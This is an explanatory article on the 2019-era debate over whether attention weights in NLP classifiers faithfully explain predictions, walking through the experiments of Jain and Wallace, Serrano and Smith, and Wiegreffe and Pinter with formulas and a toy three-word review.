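# What would it mean for attention to explain a language model? Competing definitions, and whether formal ones can settle the dispute

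## What attention weights are and why they are read as explanations

A neural network that processes text represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer combines these vectors into one by taking a weighted average. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one token's vector counts in the average, and the weights in one average sum to 1. The network computes new weights for every text. Attention is the central component of the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models.

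A large weight means that a token's vector counts for a lot, so many researchers have read the weights as explanations, taking the heavily weighted words to be the ones that led the network to its output. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of human language, have disagreed since 2019 about whether this reading is sound.

### From tokens to a prediction

The simplest case is a text classifier with a single attention layer, such as one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes the computation in general form.

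The network first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. An encoder then turns the embeddings into one new vector per token, $h_1, \dots, h_T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. In most of Jain and Wallace's experiments, the encoder is a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes the text forwards and backwards and carries information from each token to the next. So the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information about other words in the text. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used the same kind of encoder in the translation system that introduced additive attention, and describe each vector as holding information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position.

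Next, the attention layer compares every $h_t$ with a further vector, the query $q$. In question answering, $q$ encodes the question. A classifier with only one text to process can use a query that it learns in training. The comparison gives each token a score $e_t$, and two formulas for it are in common use:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q) \qquad \text{(additive)}$$

$$e_t = \frac{h_t \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}} \qquad \text{(scaled dot-product)}$$

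In the additive formula, training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $v$, which together form a small neural network. The scaled dot-product formula multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds the results and divides by the square root of $m$, the number of entries. The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $m$, so with 64 entries the scores typically spread about eight times as widely as a single entry, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ undoes this. Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both formulas and got comparable results, so the choice between them has mattered little to the dispute.

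A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to 1, so each is relative to the others. If one token's score rises and the others stay the same, the other tokens' weights fall. The layer then forms the weighted sum $c = \sum_t a_t h_t$, and an output layer with parameters $\theta$ computes the prediction $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$, where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability.

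### One layer or many

The 2019 papers dealt mainly with classifiers of this kind, in which one attention layer sits on top of a recurrent network and produces one set of weights per text. Transformers are more complicated. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent network and used attention to relate tokens to one another. Every token has its own query. The layer also derives a key and a value from each token's vector, scores each query against all the keys with the scaled dot-product, and averages the values using the resulting weights.

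Each layer of a transformer computes attention several times in parallel. Each parallel copy, called a head, has its own learned projections and therefore its own weights. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers of eight heads, and each of these 48 heads computes one set of weights per token. A three-token text therefore produces 144 sets of weights, compared with one in the recurrent classifier.

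Part of what reaches the next layer also bypasses the weighted average, because each attention layer adds its own input back to its output (a residual connection). A small network then transforms the vector at each position. To get a single weight per word from a transformer, one has to pick a head and a layer or find some way of merging them. Findings about one attention layer on a recurrent network may not carry over. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, found only a few works that had studied attention as explanation with multiple heads, and they asked for more research on how the two settings differ.

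### A review of three words

A toy case makes the single-layer classifier concrete. Because the output layer multiplies the weighted sum by $\theta$, and multiplication distributes over a sum, the score before the final conversion to a probability splits into one term per token:

$$\theta \cdot c = \sum_t a_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t) = \sum_t a_t z_t$$

Here $z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ is the evidence that the vector at position $t$ carries for the label. Suppose a film review consists of the tokens "slow", "dull" and "waste", and the label is "negative".

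| Token | Evidence for "negative" ($z$) | Attention weight ($a$) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dull | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| waste | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The output score is the sum of the products, 2.0, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of about 0.88 that the review is negative. The weights could have come from scores of 0, 0 and 2.08, since exponentiating these gives 1, 1 and 8. The example treats each $z_t$ as a fixed number, but in a real recurrent network it would also depend on the neighbouring words.

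A heatmap of the weights would colour "waste" strongly and leave the other two words almost blank, although "dull" carries the most evidence. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which is to use each word's weight as its score and highlight higher-scoring words in deeper red. Jain and Wallace print such a heatmap for a real review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time" and that their classifier rated clearly negative. They remark that it is tempting to conclude from it that "waste" is largely responsible for the rating.

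### Why people read the weights as reasons

Attention was introduced to machine translation because neural systems handled long sentences poorly. Earlier systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. Bahdanau and colleagues built a system that computed a new weighted average of the source words' vectors for each word of the translation. On an English–French test set, it scored 26.75 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), compared with 17.82 for a similar network without attention.

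The mechanism that improved translation also produced attention weights, which Bahdanau and colleagues plotted as a grid of source words against translated words. The grid was easy to check. For example, French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", and the system put most weight on "Area" when it produced "zone", then on "Economic" and "European" for the next two words. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the "importance" of a source position for the next word. Work on images also moved from convincing plots to claims about the model. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), on a system that captions photographs, presents the plotted weights as "an extra layer of interpretability" and reports that they correspond very strongly with human intuition.

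Researchers soon added attention to classifiers too. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, used one level of attention for words and another for sentences, so that the model could attend "differentially to more and less important content". Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, trained a network to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example the weights favoured "pink", the colour of a coat, over "yellow", the colour of a toy, which they took as a sign that the model understood the context. But they had picked their examples by hand from small random samples, and they warned that such interpretations "have to be taken with care" because one vector also reached the output without passing through the attention layer.

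The motive was stronger in medicine, where doctors may need grounds for trusting a prediction. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, built a model to predict heart failure from the records of about 264,000 patients and called it clinically interpretable because of its attention. They thought ordinary attention was not enough, because recurrence in the vectors that the weights multiply "hinders interpretation". They therefore moved the recurrent networks into the part that computes the weights and kept the vectors a simple linear function of the medical codes. Even then, they wrote, the weight on a visit shows which visit is influential "but not why". To score a single diagnosis or drug, they multiplied the weights by the other quantities on its path to the output, much as the product column in the table multiplies $a$ by $z$.

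The sentence that later papers most readily quote as the general view is from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016): "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace end the quotation there, but the original adds the condition that this holds at least for tasks in which the model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarization. A sentiment classifier produces one label and one set of weights, with no output words to align with the input, so a reader cannot check the weights against a dictionary. Attention weights are an imperfect match for word alignments even in translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares them with the output of a conventional word-alignment program and finds that they sometimes match neither the program's alignments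 nor intuition.

Researchers have respectable reasons for reading attention weights as explanations. The weights are part of the computation that produces the prediction, whereas most other explanation methods add a calculation afterwards. Bibal and colleagues point out that training adjusts the weights for the same task the network performs. Each token also gets one positive weight, and the weights add up to a fixed total, so they look like shares of credit. Vaswani and colleagues mention more interpretable models only as a possible "side benefit" of their design. According to Jain and Wallace, no one had formally evaluated the underlying assumption that the inputs with high weights are responsible for the output.

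### What kind of explanation, and by what standard

Bibal and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which cover one particular decision, from global explanations, which cover how a model behaves as a whole. The dispute is mostly about local explanations, such as a heatmap for one review. A finding that a certain head in a transformer regularly links verbs to their objects is global, and it could be correct without explaining why the model called this review negative.

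Most local explanations of text classifiers are feature attributions, which score each input token by its importance to one prediction. Attention weights can serve as these scores, and they are usually compared with two other kinds.

Gradient methods measure how quickly the output changes when the input at a token changes by a very small amount. Jain and Wallace take the absolute value of this rate and hold the attention weights fixed while computing it, which excludes any effect the token has by changing the weights. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the model's output when one token is removed. The whole network runs again on the shortened text, so the encoder's vectors and the attention weights can all change. Jain and Wallace measure this change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new class probabilities. Li and colleagues used a signed measure, the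 relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and found words that hurt the prediction. Their network did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive verdict, when they erased "bonehead". Attention weights cannot show that a word hurts the prediction in this way, because they are never negative.

When two attributions disagree, we need a standard for judging them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to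 trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model worked. In their more worrying case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it.

By these definitions, much of the early evidence for attention concerned plausibility. It showed that weights matched a French speaker's sense of word order, or a viewer's sense of what matters in a photograph. The match may well be a sign of faithfulness too, but showing that takes a further argument.

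The claim that the weight of 0.8 on "waste" explains the negative label has at least three possible meanings. It may mean only that the vector at that position makes up four fifths of the weighted average, which is true by construction. It may mean that the output would have been different without the word, or with different weights, which only an experiment can show. Or it may mean that the weights account for the entire path from the words to the label, including the encoder. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) treats such a "holistic explanation" as a higher bar and tests only how the vectors entering the attention layer affect the output, setting aside everything before that layer. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so before anyone can test whether attention explains a prediction, they have to specify which one they mean.

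## The view that an explanation must be faithful and exclusive

Jain and Wallace list what they would expect to observe if attention weights explained predictions. They never define "explanation" outright, but the list works as a definition with two conditions. The first, consistency, is that the weights agree with other feature attributions, such as gradients and leave-one-out scores. The second, exclusivity, is that no very different attention distribution yields the same prediction. They tested both conditions on text classifiers and question-answering models from 2019 and found that attention usually met neither. They therefore warn against using attention heatmaps to tell "just-so stories" about which words are responsible for an output.

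Both conditions are about faithfulness. A heatmap could match a film critic's judgement word for word and still fail them.

The argument for consistency is that gradients and leave-one-out scores have a known meaning, because each measures how the output responds to a change in the input. If attention ranks the words in a quite different order, it is hard to say what its ranking measures. Exclusivity needs more argument, and it is the condition that critics later attacked.

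### Two heatmaps for one review

The argument for exclusivity starts from a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large attention weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace then moved the attention to entirely different words, left every other parameter unchanged, and got 0.01 again. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would attribute the prediction to "was". But they write that "waste" and "was" "cannot simultaneously be responsible".

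Anyone who offers a heatmap as an explanation claims that the network gave its output because it weighted the highlighted words. This suggests that the output would have been different if the weight had been elsewhere. If the output stays the same under different weights, anyone who accepts the first heatmap on the basis of the output must also accept the second, even though they highlight different words.

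The toy review of "slow", "dull" and "waste" has the same problem. Its weights were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and its score for "negative" was 2.0. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 + 0 \times 2 = 2.0$$

so the probability of "negative" stays at 0.88. (A softmax never outputs exactly 0, but it can come as close as one likes.) The new heatmap leaves "waste" blank.

This is a good argument against the claim that one particular word was responsible, but it has less force when a text contains several clues and any of them would have been enough. Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction may have more than one plausible explanation. They think the model should then highlight all of them, but allow that others might settle for one that is sufficient. In one of their own examples, the question is "Where is Sandra?" and the text has one sentence in which John travels to the garden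 and another in which Sandra does. The answer occurs in both sentences, so a model could in principle take it from either. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), Tutek and Šnajder argue more generally that without knowing the plausible explanations for a dataset, nobody can tell whether a very different distribution is adversarial or just an alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject exclusivity as a requirement in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019).

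The heatmap that highlights "waste" and the one that highlights "was" may reflect the same evidence, which the recurrent encoder has spread to both positions. If so, the two sets of weights do not point to different evidence, but neither heatmap shows which words the evidence came from, and people usually want a heatmap to show that.

### Do the weights agree with other attributions?

Jain and Wallace trained models for seven two-way classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one natural language inference task (deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither). The classification data included film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), 20 Newsgroups posts about hockey or baseball, tweets that might mention a drug's side effects, and hospital discharge summaries. Average text length ranged from 8 tokens in the easiest question-answering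 task to about 2,200 in one of the hospital tasks.

Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a bidirectional recurrent network. For comparison, they used an "average" encoder, which passes each token's embedding separately through a small layer, so each vector contains no information about neighbouring words. They also tried a convolutional encoder, which combines each word with a few words on either side, and its correlations were much like the BiLSTM's.

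"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the tokens in every test text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out importance, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the number of token pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that come in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and unrelated ones a τ of about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs come in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

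The average correlation between attention and gradients in the BiLSTM was about 0.4 on SST and only about 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups. The correlations between attention and leave-one-out importance were similar or slightly lower. Many of the correlations on the shorter texts were too weak to be statistically significant. Those on the long hospital records were significant but still weak, and Jain and Wallace attributed the significance to the records' length, since a longer text has more tokens to compare.

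The averaging encoder did much better, with correlations between attention and gradients of roughly 0.65 to 0.8 on the classification sets. Some of this agreement is built in. Suppose the input at token $t$ changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed, as they do in these gradient calculations. Writing $x_t$ for that input, the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial (\theta \cdot c)}{\partial x_t} = \sum_k a_k \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_t}$$

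In an averaging model, a change at token $t$ affects only the vector $h_t$, so the sum for its gradient has a single term, a multiple of the token's own weight $a_t$. In a BiLSTM, the change also affects the vectors at other positions, and their weights enter the sum, so a token with a small weight can have a large gradient. This built-in relationship cannot fully explain the closer agreement, though, because attention over non-recurrent encoders also agreed better with leave-one-out importance, which does not hold the weights fixed.

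Jain and Wallace think the good result for averaging models matters little, since insights into such simple models are "arguably not terribly useful". They are also cautious about the bad result, because gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth and how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. They also acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower τ artificially. A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and how two methods order them is mostly noise.

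Jain and Wallace answer the noise objection by arguing that noise should affect other comparisons too, yet gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much more strongly than either agreed with attention over a BiLSTM. This reply is reasonable, but attention and the other methods may still agree on the few most important words and differ only on the rest. Jain and Wallace leave that possibility open, partly because it is unclear how many words to count as most important.

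### Do different weights change the prediction?

The simplest test of exclusivity was to shuffle the weights. For each text, Jain and Wallace randomly reassigned the same weights to the tokens 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In the toy review, moving the weight of 0.8 from "waste" to "dull" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.88 to 0.94, and moving it to "slow" lowers it to 0.79. In the real review with "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. Small changes were common across the datasets, even for texts in which one token originally had a large share of the attention. According to Bibal and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) later repeated the shuffling on recurrent models for several tasks, including paraphrase detection, and also found that the outputs changed little.

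Shuffling only samples from the alternatives. The second test searched for adversarial attention, meaning a distribution as different as possible from the model's own that leaves the prediction almost unchanged. It needs two measures of distance. For outputs, Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD), the same measure of change as in their leave-one-out scores. For attention they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of two distributions with their average:

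$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}\left[\alpha_1 \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}\left[\alpha_2 \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}\right]$$

Here $\text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when no token gets weight in both. The divergence between the two sets of weights for the toy review is about 0.42.

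The search looks for $k$ alternatives $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ to the model's own weights $\hat{\alpha}$, choosing them to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

while keeping the change in output for each alternative within a threshold $\epsilon$. The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights, and the second pushes them away from one another. For classification $\epsilon$ was 0.01, so the probability could move by at most one percentage point. For question answering it was 0.05, because small shifts across many possible answers add up. In practice an optimiser adjusted the weights step by step and paid a heavy penalty for any change beyond the threshold. Jain and Wallace then recorded, for each text, the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed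 within it.

For many texts this figure was close to 0.69, meaning the search had found weights that fell on almost entirely different tokens but gave practically the same prediction. The alternatives tended to be less different when the original attention fell mostly on a single word, but this trend was weak, and every dataset contained texts with one dominant weight and a very different alternative.

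The main exception was recognising diabetes from discharge summaries. When the model judged that a patient was diabetic, the search mostly found only attention distributions similar to the original, and moving the attention further changed the output. When the model judged that the patient was not diabetic, very different distributions left the output almost unchanged, as in the other tasks. Jain and Wallace call this "intuitively agreeable" and suggest that the positive label may depend on explicit, "high precision" signals in the text. Presumably no particular words signal the absence of diabetes, so it matters little where the model attends. Trained attention can therefore meet the exclusivity condition, at least when the evidence sits in a few words. It may fail to do so elsewhere partly because the texts often repeat the same evidence.

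*Attention is not Explanation* acknowledges substantial limits to this test. The search sets the weights directly, and the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce them itself. According to the paper, the experiment shows that other heatmaps yield equivalent predictions, so one cannot conclude that the model made its prediction *because* it attended in a certain way. The paper's wording also became more careful. An early version concluded that alternative distributions "often have no effect on model output", and a later one that they "often have modest effects".

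Other researchers have had mixed results in finding adversarial weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained an adversarial model for each task instead of setting the weights text by text. This produced different distributions for classification, but not for question answering or language inference. Meister and colleagues, in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), also obtained highly divergent attention, but accuracy dropped sharply when they kept the original model's parameters. These procedures differ from the 2019 search, so the results don't refute it, but they suggest that exclusivity is easier to break in some settings than in others.

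### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* appeared within weeks of Jain and Wallace's conference paper but defined importance differently. Serrano and Smith take a heatmap to imply a ranking in which vectors with more attention should matter more to the output. They count a set of vectors as important if erasing its attention weights changes the output, and especially if it changes the decision, meaning the class that the model rates most probable. They do not require other attributions to agree with attention, or the original weights to be the only ones that work.

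They erase a vector by setting its weight to zero and scaling up the remaining weights so that the total is again 1. Without this rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. They do not rerun the encoder. Erasing "waste" from the toy review changes the weights from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same alternative that violated exclusivity above. The score stays at 2.0, so "waste" has no importance by this measure, even though it had 0.8 of the attention.

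Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, using six architectures on each of four datasets: questions from Yahoo Answers sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp sorted by rating. Three of the architectures were hierarchical, with a final attention layer over sentences, and three were "flat", with one attention layer over all the words. Each group included one architecture with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder and one with no encoder.

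Their first experiment erased the largest weight in a document and, separately, a randomly chosen one. The largest weight nearly always had the bigger effect on the output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly near-ties, in which the two weights had been almost equal to begin with. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights themselves differed by as much as 0.4. For the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith give the share of documents in which each erasure flipped the decision:

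| Dataset | Only the largest weight flips it | Only the random weight flips it | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

When only one of the two erasures flipped the decision, it was usually the erasure of the largest weight, about three times as often as the other on Amazon and nearly nine times as often on IMDB. Attention therefore carries some information about importance. But erasing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 85% of documents on every dataset, although these models typically attend over ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant. For example, a question about sport may indicate its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough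 to classify it.

Because redundancy makes single erasures uninformative, in their second experiment they erased weights cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision flipped. In a good ranking, the top items should form a small set that the decision depends on. Finding the smallest such set would mean trying every subset, which is not feasible for long texts, so they compared attention with other rankings instead. If another ranking repeatedly flips decisions with fewer erasures, the attention ranking does not place the decisive items first.

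They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with rankings by two other measures: the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight. In the toy review, each word's gradient is proportional to its evidence $z$, so the gradient ranking starts with "dull", while the attention and product rankings both start with "waste".

Attention usually did better than the random order but often did clearly worse than the gradients. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, gradients needed fewer erasures than attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In ten of these models, gradients needed fewer in more than half of all test documents. But in 14 of the 24 models, erasing only the most attended item flipped more decisions than erasing only the item the gradients ranked first. The gradients' advantage must therefore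 come mostly from documents that need several erasures. Serrano and Smith do not treat the gradient ranking as correct either, since finding smaller sets is enough to show that attention's were not the smallest.

The encoder made a large difference here too. In flat models with a recurrent encoder, the decision often stayed the same after a large fraction of the words had been removed, whichever ranking set the order of removal. With a convolutional encoder, which lets each word interact only with its close neighbours, decisions flipped much sooner. Without any encoder they flipped sooner still, and attention then did about as well as gradients or better, although the product of the two often did better than either. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across many vectors. This would also explain why Jain and Wallace found weak correlations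 with a BiLSTM and strong ones with averaging. Meister and colleagues later found that attention correlates better with the importance of the encoder's vectors than with the importance of the input words, which fits this explanation.

Serrano and Smith's experiments also bear on Jain and Wallace's remark that simple models are not very useful to understand. Removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable for some applications in exchange for weights that track importance better, though even in these models attention was not the best ranking available.

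*Is Attention Interpretable?* concludes that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator", but limits this conclusion to the settings it examined. It covers only additive attention and only the final attention layer, and it notes that multi-headed attention could behave differently. A flipped decision is also a useful signal only when flips are hard to cause. In translation or language modelling, the output is one word from a large vocabulary and almost any change might alter it, so the test would need a new threshold. Neither this paper nor Jain and Wallace's tested a transformer.

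## The view that the verdict depends on the definition chosen

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argue that Jain and Wallace had not shown that attention fails to explain predictions, but they do not claim that it succeeds. Whether it does, they argue, depends on what one means by explanation, and a test has to consider the whole model rather than the attention weights alone.

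### Three notions under one name

Wiegreffe and Pinter find at least three notions within explainable AI: transparency, explainability and interpretability. The computer scientists they draw on do not all use these words the same way, so the definitions matter more than the labels.

Transparency, in Zachary Lipton's sense, means that a specific part of a model corresponds to something people can understand. Attention is at least partly transparent because a weighting of vectors is easy to understand, but it covers only one step of the computation.

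Cynthia Rudin defines explainability as a plausible reconstruction of how the model decided, which need not be faithful. Mark Riedl sees value in such accounts because people explain their own behaviour this way, inventing a story that justifies what they did even if it does not match what happened in their brains. By this definition, an explanation need not be the only one, so a second heatmap for the same review does not count against the first. Only human judges can then decide whether attention qualifies, and Jain and Wallace did not consult any.

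Interpretability has a stricter definition. Rudin uses the word only for a big-picture understanding of how inputs relate to outputs, like the one the coefficients of a linear regression give. Wiegreffe and Pinter think Jain and Wallace's question falls under this definition, because it is about how far each token is responsible for a prediction. Here they accept exclusivity as a well-defined requirement, because if a model can produce several very different sets of attention weights for the same prediction, studying the weights does not reveal how it gets from inputs to outputs.

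The same heatmap could therefore be a good explanation for one purpose and useless for another. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, an article for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a system whose rain forecast is actually based on the anger of the god of thunder. An explanation that cites the god's anger is faithful but implausible, and the designer needs it to fix the system.

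Pointing to other definitions does not answer Jain and Wallace, who said they were asking about faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter recognise this, and most of their paper accepts faithfulness as the standard but disputes how Jain and Wallace tested it.

### Can one swap the weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main technical objection is that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the network, because the attention layer is trained together with it. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights one text at a time and never produced a model that would compute them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter do not accept the new heatmaps as equally plausible or faithful explanations.

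They also think the search had too much freedom to fail. A two-way classifier reduces its whole input to a single number, and an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. Because the weights must sum to 1, 178 of them can vary freely, and holding the output fixed removes only one more degree of freedom. The toy review of "slow", "dull" and "waste" shows the same thing on a small scale. Its score stays at 2.0 if

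$$a_1 + 3a_2 + 2a_3 = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1,$$

which together require only that $a_1 = a_2$. Any weights that treat "slow" and "dull" equally will do, from all the attention on "waste" to none. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling had much more effect in question answering over CNN news articles, where the output is more open-ended.

This shows that the alternative weights are easy to find, but not that they are irrelevant. In their joint retrospective talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarise the blog posts in which the two sides first argued. In one post, Jain agreed that the proper unit is the attention model, not the single heatmap, but asked why people go on showing heatmaps for a handful of examples. The question is fair, because anyone who prints a heatmap for one review is making a claim about that review, and changing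 the weights for that review alone is a natural way to check it.

### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

The other objection is that people offer attention as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that an explanation isn't false or meaningless just because another one exists. Jain accepted in a post that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

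Whether two explanations conflict depends on what each one means. "The word 'waste' is enough to make this review negative" and "the word 'dull' is enough" can both be true. But the claims that "waste" supplied most of the evidence and that it supplied none contradict each other if they concern the same run of the same model. Readers can easily take a heatmap as showing how much each word contributed, because an unhighlighted word looks like one that contributed nothing.

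Even so, the two heatmaps that Jain and Wallace printed do not conflict in this way, since the model computed only one of them. In the toy review, the vector at "waste" supplied 1.6 of the score of 2.0. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, it would have supplied nothing. Both statements are correct because they describe different runs. The better argument for exclusivity is therefore that the output did not depend on which of the two heatmaps the model had.

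That argument is also weaker than it looks when the evidence is redundant. Suppose two smoke alarms go off at once and wake a household. Disconnecting either one would have made no difference, but that doesn't show that neither woke anybody. Similarly, an output that stays the same when the attention weights change does not prove that the original weights played no part. Anyone who thinks they did still needs further evidence, and calling attention "an" explanation rather than "the" explanation doesn't provide it.

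Both objections concern exclusivity. On consistency, Wiegreffe and Pinter find the experiments comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing and do not contest them. Their earlier blog post had objected that rank correlation is not always appropriate and that baselines were missing. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that Neely and colleagues (2021) later rejected the comparison altogether. They argued that it assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal, and they found little correlation among a range of feature attributions. Wiegreffe and Pinter may therefore have conceded more than they needed to.

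### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their experiments on six of Jain and Wallace's two-way classification datasets, using the same kind of network, a BiLSTM with additive attention. They report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the positive texts and mislabels few negative texts as positive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained a version of each network in which every vector always gets the same weight. If attention helps, this version should do clearly worse. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the Diabetes records, from 0.938 to 0.899 on the Anemia records, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It barely changed on the other three datasets, falling from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of business and world news articles. They dropped 20 Newsgroups and AG News, arguing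 that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case.

Under the definition behind this test, a component can explain predictions only if the model needs it to perform well. Slides for *Attention is not not Explanation* list this as a requirement of faithful explanation. But the requirement applies to a dataset and an architecture, whereas a heatmap concerns one prediction by one trained network. A network trained with attention may rely on its attention weights even if another network, trained without them, would have performed just as well. The toy review is a small example of this problem, because equal weights of one third also give a score of 2.0.

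Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that changing the weights on AG News is no evidence against attention, because attention contributes little on that dataset. But a reader who took an AG News heatmap as an explanation would still have been misled, and Jain and Wallace wanted to warn that reader. The baseline is better understood as a quick check to run before showing anyone a heatmap.

### How much do weights vary anyway?

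Neural networks start training from random values, so two runs of the same procedure end with different parameters. Jain and Wallace had reported how far their adversarial attention was from the original, but not how far apart the attention of two ordinary models would be. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting values and measured how far their attention diverged from the base model's.

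The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but on Diabetes, the texts that the model classed as negative got fairly arbitrary weights from one run to the next. Wiegreffe and Pinter are less impressed that Jain and Wallace found very different adversarial weights for those texts, because ordinary retraining already changes the weights a lot.

This keeps exclusivity as the definition but adds a tolerance, so that an alternative counts against attention only if it differs by more than chance would produce. If retraining gives much the same predictions with quite different heatmaps, one could also draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, that no heatmap should be trusted. That conclusion needs what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Without it, the eight models may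 have learned eight ways of doing the task, and each heatmap could be faithful to its own model. High variance between runs would then be little evidence for or against faithfulness. It would still rule out reading the heatmap as a fact about the task, such as which words in a discharge summary indicate that a patient does not have diabetes.

### An adversary that has to be a model

To meet their own objection about free-standing weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first while attending differently. For each text $i$, the adversary $a$ pays a penalty for departing from the base model's prediction and earns a reward for departing from its attention:

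$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda \, \text{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big)$$

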